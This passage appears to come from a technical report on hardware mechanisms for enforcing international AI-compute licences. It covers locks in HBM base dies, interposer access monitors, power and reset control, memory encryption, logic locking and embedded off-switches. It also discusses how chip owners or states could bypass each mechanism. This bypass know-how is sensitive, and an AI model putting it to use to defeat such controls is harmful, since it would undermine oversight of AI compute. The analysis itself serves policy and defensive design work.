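Some accelerators already send all their memory traffic through a second die. In AMD's MI300 series, the compute dies sit on top of four input-output dies that contain the connections to HBM. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300 Taming the Hype* calls these "active interposer" dies and says each is about 370 square millimetres and has two HBM controllers and 64 megabytes of cache. According to AMD's white paper on the series, each compute die gathers its memory traffic in one cache and sends it down through 16 channels, each 64 bytes wide.

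AMD has kept this arrangement. AMD's white paper on the MI350 series describes two larger input-output dies with four controllers each. In the MI455X, each of the two base dies has six HBM4 controllers and connects to six stacks, according to the hardware site ServeTheHome. Intel's Ponte Vecchio also has the HBM controllers in its base dies, along with a large cache, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023).

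These products show that a die other than the compute die can handle memory traffic at full speed. A lock in the same place would need no extra crossing, so it would avoid most of the 144 watts. It could block requests before or after they reach the base die's cache. The MI455X's cache can supply up to 54 terabytes a second, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, so a lock in front of it would have to check about 840 billion 64-byte requests a second. A lock behind the cache, at the memory controllers, would have to check about 364 billion, but the compute dies could still use whatever the cache held.

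The base die could also block access to only part of the memory. AMD lets operators divide an MI350 into as many as eight virtual accelerators, each with one compute die and 36 of the 288 gigabytes of memory. Similar controls might enforce a licence that limits an accelerator to a small share of its memory, which would restrict the size of the models it could run. The limit would have to apply from start-up, because AMD's usual setting spreads neighbouring addresses across all eight stacks, and blocking one stack while a program was running would almost always break the program.

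However, AMD designs the base dies as well as the compute dies. An outside party would have to either trust AMD's account of the base dies or audit them, and each is a large die made with an advanced process and full of controllers, caches and network circuits. A separate security die could hold the licence and send the base dies permission to unlock the memory, but AMD would still be responsible for the lock.

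### The HBM base die

Every access to a memory stack also passes through the base die at the bottom of the stack, which a different company usually makes. Until recently, the base die had little room for circuits that could control access. The market research firm TrendForce describes the base dies of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, as simple pass-throughs for signals. With HBM4, manufacturers began making base dies with the processes used for logic chips, which allow much more complicated circuits.

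Customers will soon be able to order custom base dies for HBM4E, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* describes two approaches. A custom base die can keep the standard memory interface and add circuits behind it, or it can take over the memory controller and connect to the compute die through a narrower link. TSMC plans to make the second kind with a 3-nanometre-class process.

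At the end of 2026 these custom parts are close to production but not yet in common use. The memory maker SK hynix showed HBM4E at a trade fair in June. Wccftech, in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026), gives its top speed as 4 terabytes a second per stack and expects NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra to use it first. TrendForce reports that SK hynix will use a 12-nanometre process for mainstream base dies and a 3-nanometre process for those in NVIDIA's top GPUs and Google's AI chips. Micron has ordered base dies from TSMC for production in 2027. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) also lists OpenAI and AMD among the companies planning custom HBM.

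A lock behind the standard interface looks like the best way to control memory without changing the compute die. The base die would receive commands as usual but would pass them to the memory dies only while the lock was open. A simple on-off lock would not have to delay each command, so the compute die's controller could keep its normal timing. When the lock closed, the controller would get no valid data.

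The security die would operate the locks much as it would operate a keyed clock enable, by signing a nonce from each base die every few minutes. An owner who cut the wires between the dies would lose access to the memory when the last approval expired. The circuit that checks the signatures could be tiny, though a quantum-resistant signature scheme might need a larger one.

To bypass these locks, an owner would have to tamper with the base dies or replace whole stacks with unlocked ones. Replacing a stack would require a supply of unlocked stacks and would mean removing and reattaching parts with thousands of tiny connections. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM, so an agreement would initially need the help of only a few companies, but it would also have to cover new producers, including those in China.

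Moving the memory controller into the base die would allow finer control. The compute die would then send whole requests instead of low-level commands, and the base die could refuse some, delay others or return an error. *TokenStack* (2026), a research design for running language models, puts the controller in the base die, which makes that die the only connection between a memory stack and the rest of the system.

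The base die could then slow an accelerator safely, because the compute die would just wait longer for data. Suppose a model has 200 gigabytes of weights and generates text for one user, reading every weight once per token (a word or part of a word). At 23.3 terabytes a second, memory bandwidth allows about 117 tokens a second. Cutting the bandwidth to 1 per cent would reduce that to about one token a second.

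This version needs a compute die with the new kind of link, but accelerator designers have commercial reasons to build one. Yogananda and Li estimate that the link would free 16.85 square millimetres of the compute die for each memory stack, or about 200 for twelve stacks. It would also free 61 per cent of the die edge that the memory now occupies. The base die would grow by about 7 square millimetres, mostly to hold the link.

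Heat limits how much more a base die can do, because the memory dies sit directly above it. In the simulation of a 16-high stack, moving the controller raised the temperature of the hottest memory die from 85 to 89.5 degrees Celsius, against a limit of 95. A more efficient link instead lowered it to 82.8 degrees. The controller used only about half a watt, so a licence check would make little difference to the temperature, but a processor that analysed the accelerator's work might.

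Petrie and Aarne see memory as a promising place for such a processor. Its design would transfer between accelerators more easily than those of many other components, and it could take snapshots of the accelerator's data and recheck a random sample of its calculations. A lock needs neither ability, and leaving them out would make the base die easier to audit.

Even a simple lock would sit inside a commercial die made with a 3- or 12-nanometre process, which few states could produce in a factory they fully trusted. Auditors could focus on the lock and any wires that might bypass it, without having to understand the whole accelerator. The accelerator's designer could also refuse to buy locked memory. According to TrendForce, NVIDIA sets the requirements for its HBM, SK hynix stacks the memory, and TSMC makes the logic die and assembles the package. NVIDIA would therefore have a strong say in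 whether to add a lock, even if its compute dies didn't change.

### Monitors in an active interposer

Williams and colleagues prefer to put security circuits in the interposer, so that chiplets from untrusted suppliers can communicate only through a trusted part. *2.5D Root of Trust: Secure System-Level Integration of Untrusted Chiplets* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) describes the most detailed version for memory, which places a monitor between each memory chiplet and the shared bus. Each monitor has a table of rules, and each rule specifies a core, a range of addresses, and whether the core may read, write or do both.

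A rule stores the range as an address A and a mask M, whose 1s mark the bits that are free to vary. The range runs from

A AND (NOT M) to A OR M

If the last 12 bits can vary, for example, one rule covers 4,096 addresses. Matching a request to a rule takes only simple bitwise logic. The monitor blocks any request that doesn't match a rule and returns an error. The interposer attaches each core's identity to its requests, so a malicious chiplet can't send requests under another's identity.

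In one simulation, several cores worked on parts of the same calculation. The rules allowed core 2 to access most of a block of memory, but not the address where core 1 stored its result. When core 2 tried to overwrite that result, the monitor stopped the request before it reached the memory. Another check inspects the data being written and can stop a core from copying a secret key into shared memory.

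The address check added no clock cycles, because the monitor did it while the bus was still handling the address. The data check added one cycle to the writes it checked. Across the whole design, the security circuits raised power use by 13 per cent and lengthened the shortest possible clock cycle by about 1 per cent.

Those results come from a simulated system of 64 small microcontroller cores (ARM Cortex-M0) and four 1-megabyte memories. Its shortest cycle was 9.83 nanoseconds, or about 102 million cycles a second. At one check per cycle, the four monitors could handle at most about 407 million requests a second. An accelerator with 20 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth would need 768 times as many checks per second. With a monitor on each of 384 HBM channels, each would have to run eight times as fast as in the simulation. That seems achievable with a newer process than the simulated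 90-nanometre one, but each check might then take several of the shorter cycles.

The same design could enforce a licence more simply. The monitors already block anything that no rule allows, so the security die could erase the rules when the licence expired. The monitors would then block every request until a new licence restored the rules.

When several chiplets keep copies of the same data, the system must check coherence messages, which tell each chiplet when a copy has changed, as well as ordinary requests. A malicious chiplet could use valid coherence messages to take ownership of data it isn't allowed to access, then write back a false value. The review by Williams and colleagues describes checkers that guard against this. One kind sits where each chiplet's messages enter the interposer. It reads the message in one step, looks up the chiplet's permissions in the next, and stops the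 system if the chiplet has requested a forbidden address. Another sits beside the memory controllers and hides messages about protected data from chiplets that have no access to it.

The checkers slowed programs by about 4 per cent on average in a model of a 64-core RISC-V system running SPEC 2006, a set of test programs for general-purpose processors, on one core at a time. Programs that seldom needed data from outside their caches lost very little speed, while those with heavy coherence traffic lost more. The slowdown on an AI accelerator could be smaller or larger. An accelerator can hide some delay by keeping thousands of requests in progress, but it also moves far more data than the modelled system.

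Nabeel and colleagues assume that the chiplets may be malicious but that the machine's surroundings are trustworthy, and they leave out physical attacks by the owner. Under an AI treaty, however, the owner might be the main threat, so the monitors would need protection against tampering, and the memory should open only under licensed rules.

An active interposer does not have to be one large chip. Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining its circuits to a small area, which would allow a manufacturer to use something like Intel's embedded bridges, small pieces of silicon that connect neighbouring dies. A bridge between the compute die and an HBM stack could then be the security die. An older factory that a state trusted could perhaps make this bridge. However, each bridge would have to carry 2,048 signals at 8 gigabits a second each, and no published design seems to have shown this with a 65-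 or 90-nanometre process.

### Controlling the memory's supply, reset or start-up

The security die could leave the data wires alone and stop the memory in a cruder way. According to Tom's Hardware, HBM4 allows 0.97 or 1.07 volts for its core supply and offers several lower voltages for the data signals. If a stack draws 40 watts, mostly at 1.07 volts, the core supply carries about 37 amperes. A switch that wasted no more than 1 per cent of the power could have a resistance of

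0.4 W ÷ (37 A)² ≈ 290 millionths of an ohm

That is more than 50 times the resistance allowed for a switch on a 1,500-ampere compute supply. A package with twelve stacks would need one switch per stack, but each would be fairly easy to build.

Holding a memory stack in reset is even easier, because its reset input takes almost no current. It also depends less on the compute die's designer than holding the compute die in reset does. The circuits that respond are in the memory, so the compute die's designer can't choose to leave some of them running. The package designer would route the reset wire through the security die, which would release the stack from reset only with a valid licence.

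Both methods lose the main advantage of controlling memory, because an owner who opened the package would have to restore only a few power connections or one reset wire per stack, and could leave all 2,048 data wires in place. If the memory's power comes from the board, the owner could restore it without opening the package.

Controlling the start-up procedure is weaker still. After a reset, the memory controller has to configure the stack and adjust the timing of its signals. The security die could hold back one of these steps, but the procedure follows a published standard, so another controller could carry it out. To prevent this, the step would need to include a secret or signed message that the base die checked, which would be a lock like the one already described. As with firmware, the security die would also need a way to reset memory that was already running.

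Stopping the memory by cutting its power or resetting it would probably erase its contents, because refreshing stops. A lock in the base die can avoid this. Yogananda and Li model a base die that takes over refreshing while the rest of the controller stays on the compute die. In their model, this adds only 0.24 square millimetres and 0.12 watts per stack, with no loss of bandwidth. Such a base die could block the compute die's requests while keeping the data intact.

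### Encrypting the traffic

A die in the data path could also encrypt everything that goes into memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for AES-GCM, a common method that keeps data secret and detects changes. They assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the H100's peak rate for 8-bit integer arithmetic:

3 × 10¹² bytes/s × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations/s) ≈ 11%

For NVLink's 900 gigabytes a second, the same sum gives about 3 per cent.

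The result for a current accelerator depends on which number format is used to measure its computing speed. AMD's specifications for the MI455X list a memory bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes a second, 3.6 terabytes a second for links to other accelerators in the same system, and 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit integer operations a second. But chip designers have recently put more effort into 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, for which Tom's Hardware lists the MI455X's peak as 20.13 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The H100's peak is the same for both formats.

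| Traffic to encrypt | H100 | MI455X, by integer rate | MI455X, by floating-point rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 11% | 35% | 9% |
| Links to other accelerators | 3% | 5% | 1% |

None of these percentages can be used to predict how much an accelerator would slow down. Circuits built for multiplying matrices can't run AES efficiently, so a designer would use dedicated encryption engines. If each engine processed 16 bytes a cycle at 1 gigahertz, the MI455X would need about 1,460 of them, or roughly four per memory channel.

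Memory is also awkward to encrypt because AES-GCM needs a fresh nonce each time it encrypts something with the same key, and reusing one can expose the data. Each time the accelerator overwrites a block of memory, the encryption engine has to use a new nonce and store it. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, 432 gigabytes of HBM would need 54 gigabytes of counters. Designers can reduce this by sharing counters between blocks, but the engine then has to do more work when a counter changes.

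Encryption protects the stored data from someone who taps the wires, but it doesn't stop an owner from using the memory. An owner who had bypassed the security die could write new, unencrypted data to the same cells. To prevent that, the base die would have to reject requests that didn't come through the security die.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a cheaper way to authenticate network traffic, which could also work here: check only a random sample. Suppose the receiver checks one block in 100 and an attacker changes 1,000 blocks. The chance that it misses every change is

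0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Sampling cuts the work about a hundredfold but leaves the data readable. Enforcing a licence by sending the base die a signed message every few minutes would take even less work.

### What still runs without HBM

If HBM is blocked, the compute dies can still use on-chip memory. On the MI350, each compute die has a 4-megabyte cache, and each of its compute units has another 192 kilobytes of cache and working memory. Together the compute dies hold about 80 megabytes, and the input-output dies have a further 256 megabytes of cache. According to xpu.pub (2026), the MI455X removes the small cache in each compute unit and moves the compute dies' larger cache into the base dies, where it is shared. A lock at the HBM would leave the compute dies 192 megabytes, but a lock between them and the shared cache would leave them very little memory.

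A 192-megabyte cache could hold 384 million 4-bit weights. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, so storing them all in cache would take more than 1,000 accelerators. Some AI processors run models entirely from on-chip memory, but their makers design them for it. An accelerator built around HBM normally keeps its programs and address tables in HBM too. To run it without HBM, an owner would probably need different firmware, which secure boot would reject unless the designer had signed it.

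Links to other machines are a bigger gap. ServeTheHome puts the MI455X's total link bandwidth at just over 2.3 terabytes a second in each direction, about a tenth of its HBM bandwidth. AMD's white paper on the chip describes systems in which 72 GPUs share memory. If the security dies locked the memory of only some of those GPUs, the locked GPUs might be able to use the memory of the others. The host computer's memory could be another substitute.

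Work that reads a lot of data for each calculation would run at about a tenth of its normal speed if the data came over those links. Training might slow down less, because large matrix multiplications use each number many times. To keep its 8-bit floating-point circuits fully busy, an MI455X has to do about 860 operations for each byte it reads from HBM, or about 8,750 for each byte that arrives over the links. An owner could reorganise some calculations to get closer to 8,750 operations per byte, so a memory lock alone might leave the chip with more than a tenth of its useful output.

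The security die could also lock the links. They carry about 4.6 terabytes a second in both directions combined, a fifth as much as the memory, and both Rubin and the MI455X already have separate input-output dies for them. Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock on the network connection, partly because a third party may be able to add one by replacing an existing network card.

An accelerator with every link closed couldn't receive new programs or send out results, even if its HBM still worked. But the lock would have to cover the server's slow management connections too, because text takes up so little data. A management connection that carried 50 kilobytes a second could deliver about 12,500 tokens a second at 4 bytes each. An accelerator with a model already in its HBM could keep answering questions over that connection, so locking the memory is worthwhile even if the security die also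 controls the faster links.

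## What must the compute die's designer build in?

A security die can stop an unmodified compute die by withholding power, a clock or memory, as long as the owner can't get the same thing elsewhere. Withholding a key or a licence works only if the compute die's designer has added circuits that block the die's work until they have checked a secret or a signature. The strongest published design spreads thousands of these circuits across the die.

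### Four levels of cooperation

The controls need four levels of help from the designer:

- None: the designer provides only what it already gives to companies that build boards around its chips.
- Data: the designer hands over confidential information, such as the positions of the power bumps, but changes nothing.
- Signed code: the designer signs new firmware or supplies keys.
- Circuits: the designer changes the compute die itself, including its boot ROM.

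Higher levels generally take longer. Petrie's firmware design would take about a year, while getting new hardware into all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. Petrie and Aarne note that several companies make components for each accelerator, so some firmware changes wouldn't need the main designer's help.

Chip companies closely guard the data about their dies. In *ToSHI*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues study the security of packages that combine dies from different suppliers. They explain that the company designing the package can't see the layouts of the dies it buys, and gets the test patterns only if the suppliers agree. They conclude that only a die's own designer can check it for hidden changes, and that no independent body does this work.

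They have in mind a package designer who buys dies on the open market. NVIDIA and AMD design their packages around their own compute dies, so nobody can add a security die to those packages without their permission or a law that compels them. The four levels measure the technical help needed beyond that permission.

The table ranks the variants of the four controls. No published source ranks them this way, so the placements are inferences from how each control works. In every case, the packager (the company that assembles the package) also has to fit the security die.

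| Control | Designer's help | Packager | Board maker | Memory maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: turn off the board's regulators | None | Add a pin for the control line | Connect it to the regulators | — |
| Clock: withhold the board's reference | None | Add clock pins to the security die | Route the clock through them | — |
| Clock: hold the board's reset or power-good line | None | Add pins | Route the line through them | — |
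| Clock: use the existing power-brake wires | None | Add pins | Connect the wires | — |
| Memory: lock each HBM base die | None | Connect the security die to every stack | — | Build the locks |
| Memory: cut each stack's power or hold its reset | Data | Route the supply or reset through the security die | Leave out other connections | Give the start-up order |
| Memory: on-off gate in an active bridge | Data | Build and fit the bridges | — | Give signal details |
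| Power: turn off regulators inside the package | Data | Fit the regulators and bury the control line | Supply a higher voltage | — |
| Power: switch or convert the main supply | Data | Fit the switch or converter in the power path | Supply a suitable voltage | — |
| Power: supply only the phase-locked loop's rail | Data | Route the rail inside the package | Leave the rail off the board | — |
| Clock: make the reference inside the package | Data | Route the clock inside the package | Leave the clock off the board | — |
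| Clock: hold a reset line inside the package | Data | Route the line inside the package | Leave the line off the board | — |
| Firmware: store it, or check the flash traffic | Data | Route the flash connection inside the package | Leave out other connections | — |
| Power: slow the chip by lowering its voltage | Signed code | Fit adjustable regulators | Supply a suitable voltage | — |
| Firmware: approval check in updatable code | Signed code | Connect the two dies | — | — |
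| Firmware: approval check in the boot ROM | Circuits | Connect the dies and record the key | — | — |
| Firmware: deliver it between dies, or release its key | Circuits | Connect the two dies | — | — |
| Clock: supply the fast clock | Circuits | Match the lengths of the clock wires | — | — |
| Clock: keyed clock enable | Circuits | Connect the two dies | — | — |
| Memory: separate die that blocks or encrypts traffic | Circuits | Fit roughly one large die per stack | — | — |
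| Memory: lock in the accelerator's own base die | Circuits | Connect the security die | — | — |
| Memory: HBM base die with its own controller | Circuits | Wire the new link | — | Build the controller and lock |
| Memory: rule-checking monitors in an interposer | Circuits | Build the active interposer | — | — |

Five controls need nothing from the designer, but four of them run through the board, where the owner can undo them. The fifth is the locked HBM base die, which doesn't depend on the board and leaves the work to the memory maker. Other controls need only data from the designer. The hardest of these to bypass require a lot of work from the packager, who might have to fit a 1,500-ampere converter under the compute dies.

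The designer's help also affects what a licence can limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says a licence could meter quantities such as running time, energy, clock cycles, memory traffic and multiply-accumulates, the basic operations of matrix multiplication. A security die can measure time by itself, energy if it converts the power, cycles if it supplies the fast clock, and memory traffic if it sits in the data path. It can't count multiply-accumulates from outside the compute die, so to license a fixed amount of arithmetic, the parties would need the compute die to report its own count and would have to trust it.

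### Supplies and secrets

A compute die works equally well on any steady 0.8-volt supply and any clean 100-megahertz clock, whoever provides them. Withholding them therefore lets the security die enforce a licence only as long as the owner can't connect a substitute. The only obstacles to connecting one are physical: short wires, large currents, buried connections and the risk of breaking the package.

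An owner who doesn't know a 256-bit key can't guess it, however good their tools are. But the key only gives the security die control if a circuit blocks the compute die's work when the key is missing. The compute die's designer has to build in that circuit where the owner can't bypass it.

The lock could go in the HBM base die instead of the compute die. This is promising because it puts a secret in a part that the compute die needs and the owner can't easily replace.

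Withholding secret data that the chip needs to work probably wouldn't remove the need for a checking circuit. Petrie and Aarne discuss this approach as a response to tampering. Damage to an enclosure would destroy a key, and without the key the accelerator couldn't decrypt its firmware or the tuned settings it needs to run properly. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated owner, who could unlock every chip after obtaining the firmware once. A single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware.

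Tuned settings could be a little safer if they differed from chip to chip, but an owner could still record a chip's settings during a licensed start and reuse them, or perhaps find new ones by experiment. Data that stays the same can't expire, so a licence needs a fresh exchange each time and a circuit that checks the exchange.

An owner would have to replace the power supply in each of 10,000 packages separately, though practice would make the work quicker, whereas a leaked key or a flaw in the checking logic could unlock all 10,000 at once. Petrie and Aarne make this point about states that openly break a treaty. Such a state could assign thousands of experts to find a logical flaw, then exploit it across its whole fleet. Physical attacks would depend on equipment, time and the share of chips that survived.

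### Can the accelerator be a black box?

Petrie and Aarne claim that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. This is most convincing for the network connection. Network cards follow published standards, and data-centre owners already swap them. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards in NVIDIA's NVL72 systems. A third party would not need to know how the GPU works to build a card that blocks all traffic when there is no licence.

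The makers of controls placed closer to the compute die need confidential details of its internals, such as the memory controller's timing or where current enters the die, even though the die is supposed to be a black box.

A network interlock also can't detect what the accelerator is doing with a model already in its memory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could read that memory directly, using a feature that NVIDIA supports for other companies' devices. But the data would pass through the accelerator's own circuits, and they warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake it. In April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also blocked such access.

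The parties could instead test the chip from outside, by withholding its power or clock and measuring whether it stops. The logic cannot run without power, so a test of the main power supply is conclusive if they have found every rail that could supply it. A clock test is less conclusive, because a die that stops in a hundred tests might still have a fallback oscillator that starts only under other conditions. An outsider treating the compute die as a black box could therefore rely more on cutting its power than on withholding its clock, even though building the power control takes more of the designer's data.

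### Chips that start locked

Chip designers have been building secrets into circuits for nearly two decades, originally to stop factories from making and selling extra copies. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) proposed chips that are each locked differently when they leave the factory.

Their method changes the chip's control logic, which moves between a set of states stored in flip-flops. With k flip-flops there are 2ᵏ possible states, and the original design uses only m of them. The designer turns the unused states into a maze that leads to the normal starting state. Activation then works like this:

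1. When the chip powers on, a small circuit measures tiny random differences left by manufacturing and uses them to choose the initial state. This is almost always somewhere in the maze.
2. The factory reads that state and sends it to the designer.
3. The designer, who has the only map, works out the sequence of inputs that leads to the normal starting state.
4. The factory enters the sequence and the chip begins to work.

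The paper's small example has 5 original states and 27 added ones, stored in five flip-flops. A chip that picked its initial state at random would have a 5 in 32 chance of starting unlocked. With 40 flip-flops, the chance would be

5 ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 220 billion

The maze also contains "black hole" states, which trap anyone who tries random inputs and let the designer disable a chip remotely. In a later paper, *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*, Alkabani and Koushanfar gave each major circuit block on a chip its own lock, which the rights owner could open or close remotely.

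This protects a designer from a dishonest factory much better than it would protect a treaty from a dishonest owner. A chip's manufacturing differences are meant to stay the same for life, and so is the sequence that unlocks it, so an owner who saved the sequence could restart the chip indefinitely. The remote monitoring that Alkabani and Koushanfar describe also needs a connection to the chip, for example over the internet, and an owner could cut that connection. The lock also depends on keeping the map secret, but the parties to a treaty would want to publish the design so that everyone could inspect it.

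In logic locking, the designer adds gates among a circuit's ordinary ones so that the circuit works properly only with the right key. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) describes the basic method, in which each added gate takes one bit of the key. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1, while an XNOR gate does the opposite. The paper's example adds one gate of each kind to a circuit that selects one of two inputs. The circuit then works properly only if the first key bit is 0 and the second is 1. With 128 such gates, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

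Attackers seldom have to try every possible key. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found weaknesses in most of these schemes. A locked circuit's structure can reveal its key, and a machine-learning attack has recovered key bits with up to 100 per cent accuracy from some schemes designed to prevent this.

Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the description of the circuit, then adding a second circuit that corrects the outputs. In their tests, this resisted attack better than earlier schemes and added less to the circuit. But they considered only attackers who don't have a working chip to compare with the locked design. An accelerator owner who has ever held a licence has one, so the tests leave out the most relevant attacker. The tests also used standard benchmark circuits, which are far smaller than an accelerator.

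Basic logic locking would make a poor licence even if it were unbreakable. The gates determine the correct key, so every chip with the same layout has the same key, and it never expires. If a security die supplied that key at each start, an owner who captured it once could unlock every chip of that model.

Intel, however, already sells processors with functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock, under the name Intel On Demand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites this as a working example of chip licensing. It also suggests that an accelerator designer might agree to something similar because governments that could reliably monitor chips might allow their sale in more countries. The paper adds that governments might want extremely high confidence before relaxing any export controls.

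### Embedded off-switches

Petrie replaces the fixed key with renewable licences and puts the check in thousands of "security blocks". Each block contains a random-number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, storage for the usage allowance, and a small piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work.

The signature checker takes up most of the space. A compact one needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, whereas the random-number generator can need as few as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. For an H100-sized chip with 10,000 blocks, that gives

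10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The essential piece of logic can be very simple. In Petrie's smallest example, it is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. The designer can put the blocks where signals arrive early enough that the added delay doesn't slow the chip. Petrie also suggests placing the transistors that do the checking right beside those that perform the function, so that anyone who tried to cut out the check would risk breaking the function.

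The large number of blocks is what makes physical attacks expensive. Suppose that each edit to a chip took one machine an hour. Bypassing a single check on 10,000 chips would take 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. Bypassing half the blocks on each chip would take

5,000 × 10,000 = 50 million hours

or about 5,700 years of machine time.

Petrie reasons that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, because a fault in any part of the chip would spoil the whole computation. Whether this is true depends on where the designer puts the blocks. Makers often sell GPUs with a few faulty cores switched off, and the rest work normally. If each core's blocks affected only that core, an attacker could disable the blocks in some cores and use just those cores. Putting blocks on shared routes, such as the network between cores and memory, would prevent this.

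The choice of signature is a more pressing problem. Petrie's transistor count assumes elliptic-curve signatures, which no longer look safe. Partly for this reason, Petrie wanted each chip to have several kinds of block, including some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with no cryptography.

In one version without cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. The nonce specifies 50 of them, and the licence must contain their values. Each licence reveals some of the secret bits, so Petrie would issue these licences monthly and allows for about 100 over five years. By then an attacker might know half the bits and have to guess 25 of the 50 needed for a licence. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year at one guess a second, but it could be much quicker if each failed guess triggered a new nonce.

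Quantum-resistant signatures would make the licences much larger. If each of 10,000 blocks needed its own elliptic-curve signature, one renewal would come to 640 kilobytes. With SLH-DSA-128s, at 7,856 bytes a signature, it would be 79 megabytes. The authoriser could avoid this by signing a single summary of all the nonces and adding a short proof for each block that the summary includes that block's nonce. Each block would still need a circuit to check the new kind of signature.

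### What a security die could add

Petrie's design has no separate security die. The accelerator's own management processor could collect the nonces, pass them to the owner and return the licences to the right blocks. That processor doesn't have to be trustworthy, because each block checks its own licence.

A security die could distribute the licences, though this is an inference. It would add little if it only relayed messages, but would be more useful if it held one licence for the whole package and signed the blocks' nonces itself, as with a keyed clock enable.

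This would also ease a worry about secrecy. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each renewal, which might alarm the owners of isolated data centres, because nonces look like random data and a malicious chip could hide stolen information in them. Ten kilobytes is only enough for about 600 nonces of 128 bits, and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. If a security die answered the blocks inside the package, it would have to send out only its own 16-byte nonce.

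Petrie fixes the authoriser's public key in the chip's wiring, so it is the same on every chip of that model. If the blocks also used a hardwired public key to authenticate security dies, every security die would need the same private key, and an attacker who extracted it from one die could unlock all the chips.

Each security die could instead have its own key and a certificate, a statement signed by the authoriser that the key is genuine. A block would check the certificate and then the die's signature. The certificate would have to name one package, and each block would need a small permanent identifier for the package it was in. Otherwise a key stolen from one package would work in all of them. Petrie's main design avoids the need for this identifier.

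Petrie also mentions putting some of the blocks in parts that are hard to reach, such as the logic layer of an HBM stack. Memory makers could build those blocks without waiting for the compute die's designer, and the same security die could serve these blocks and the ones in the compute die.

### One processor or many blocks?

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into an accelerator: Petrie's blocks, a single guarantee processor in a protective enclosure, and the performance counters that accelerators already have. The blocks are redundant, but they are spread over the chip with no single boundary to defend. The enclosed processor has such a boundary but no redundancy. The counters would be the simplest to use but also the easiest to cheat, because their makers intended them for debugging and firmware can access them.

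Ansari suggests using counters for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. Counters mostly need signed code from the compute die's designer, and the blocks need new circuits. An enclosed processor could need anything from no help to a redesigned die, depending on how it stops the accelerator. The enclosure protects the processor from tampering, but it doesn't make the accelerator depend on the processor. A security die that served many blocks would combine the two approaches, because auditors could inspect it outside the compute die, and the compute die would have thousands of places where it would stop without the security die.

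The comparison comes from a wider survey in which Ansari rates 20 hardware-level ways to govern AI: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The four ratings, from most to least ready, are "currently deployable" (working prototypes or products exist), "near-term" (only engineering remains), "requires R&D" and "speculative" (there is no clear route to a working system). The table lists the ratings most relevant to a security die.

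| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Remote licence checks built on existing security features | Near-term |
| Remote licence checks that resist a state with the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remotely slowing or disabling chips | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
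| Requiring several parties to sign before a training run starts | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. One processor and many blocks get the same rating, so the ratings are no reason to prefer the single processor. Judging by the ratings, an agreement signed soon would have to rely on existing features, which designers didn't build to withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory.

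Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block. Designers of smartcards and payment terminals add circuitry to hide a chip's secrets from anyone who measures its power use, and to detect attempts to disturb its voltage. Petrie's main design stores no secret in the blocks, so it doesn't need the first kind of protection. It does need the second, and quantum-resistant signatures may add more transistors. But the chip has room for larger blocks. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would take up 5 per cent of an H100-sized chip, and 1,000 would take up 0.5 per cent.

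The survey sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could also disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use. States could edit circuits directly, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a capable state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. That judgement is fair if each chip has thousands of blocks, but much less safe if each has only one check, because the same reasoning about machine time then suggests that editing 10,000 chips would take a little over a year.

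Ansari thinks a state is more dangerous as part of the supply chain, where it could add a hidden weakness to every chip during design, manufacture or packaging. Petrie and Aarne share this concern, since states bound by a treaty may also help design and make the hardware.

Relying on the designer suits export controls better than a treaty. A government that wants to control exports can ask a company under its own laws to build the off-switches, and both want them to work against foreign buyers. Under a treaty, the same company might be supplying its own government's data centres. The other parties would have to consider that a company that built 10,000 blocks into the compute die could also have built in a way to turn them all on.

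## What happens to running work when a control stops the chip?

When a chip stops suddenly, the job running on it usually loses the work it has done since it last saved its progress. In training, one stopped accelerator can also hold up thousands of others, so even rare false stops waste a lot of computing time. A more serious danger is that someone could use the control to shut down a rival's data centre.

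### What each stop destroys

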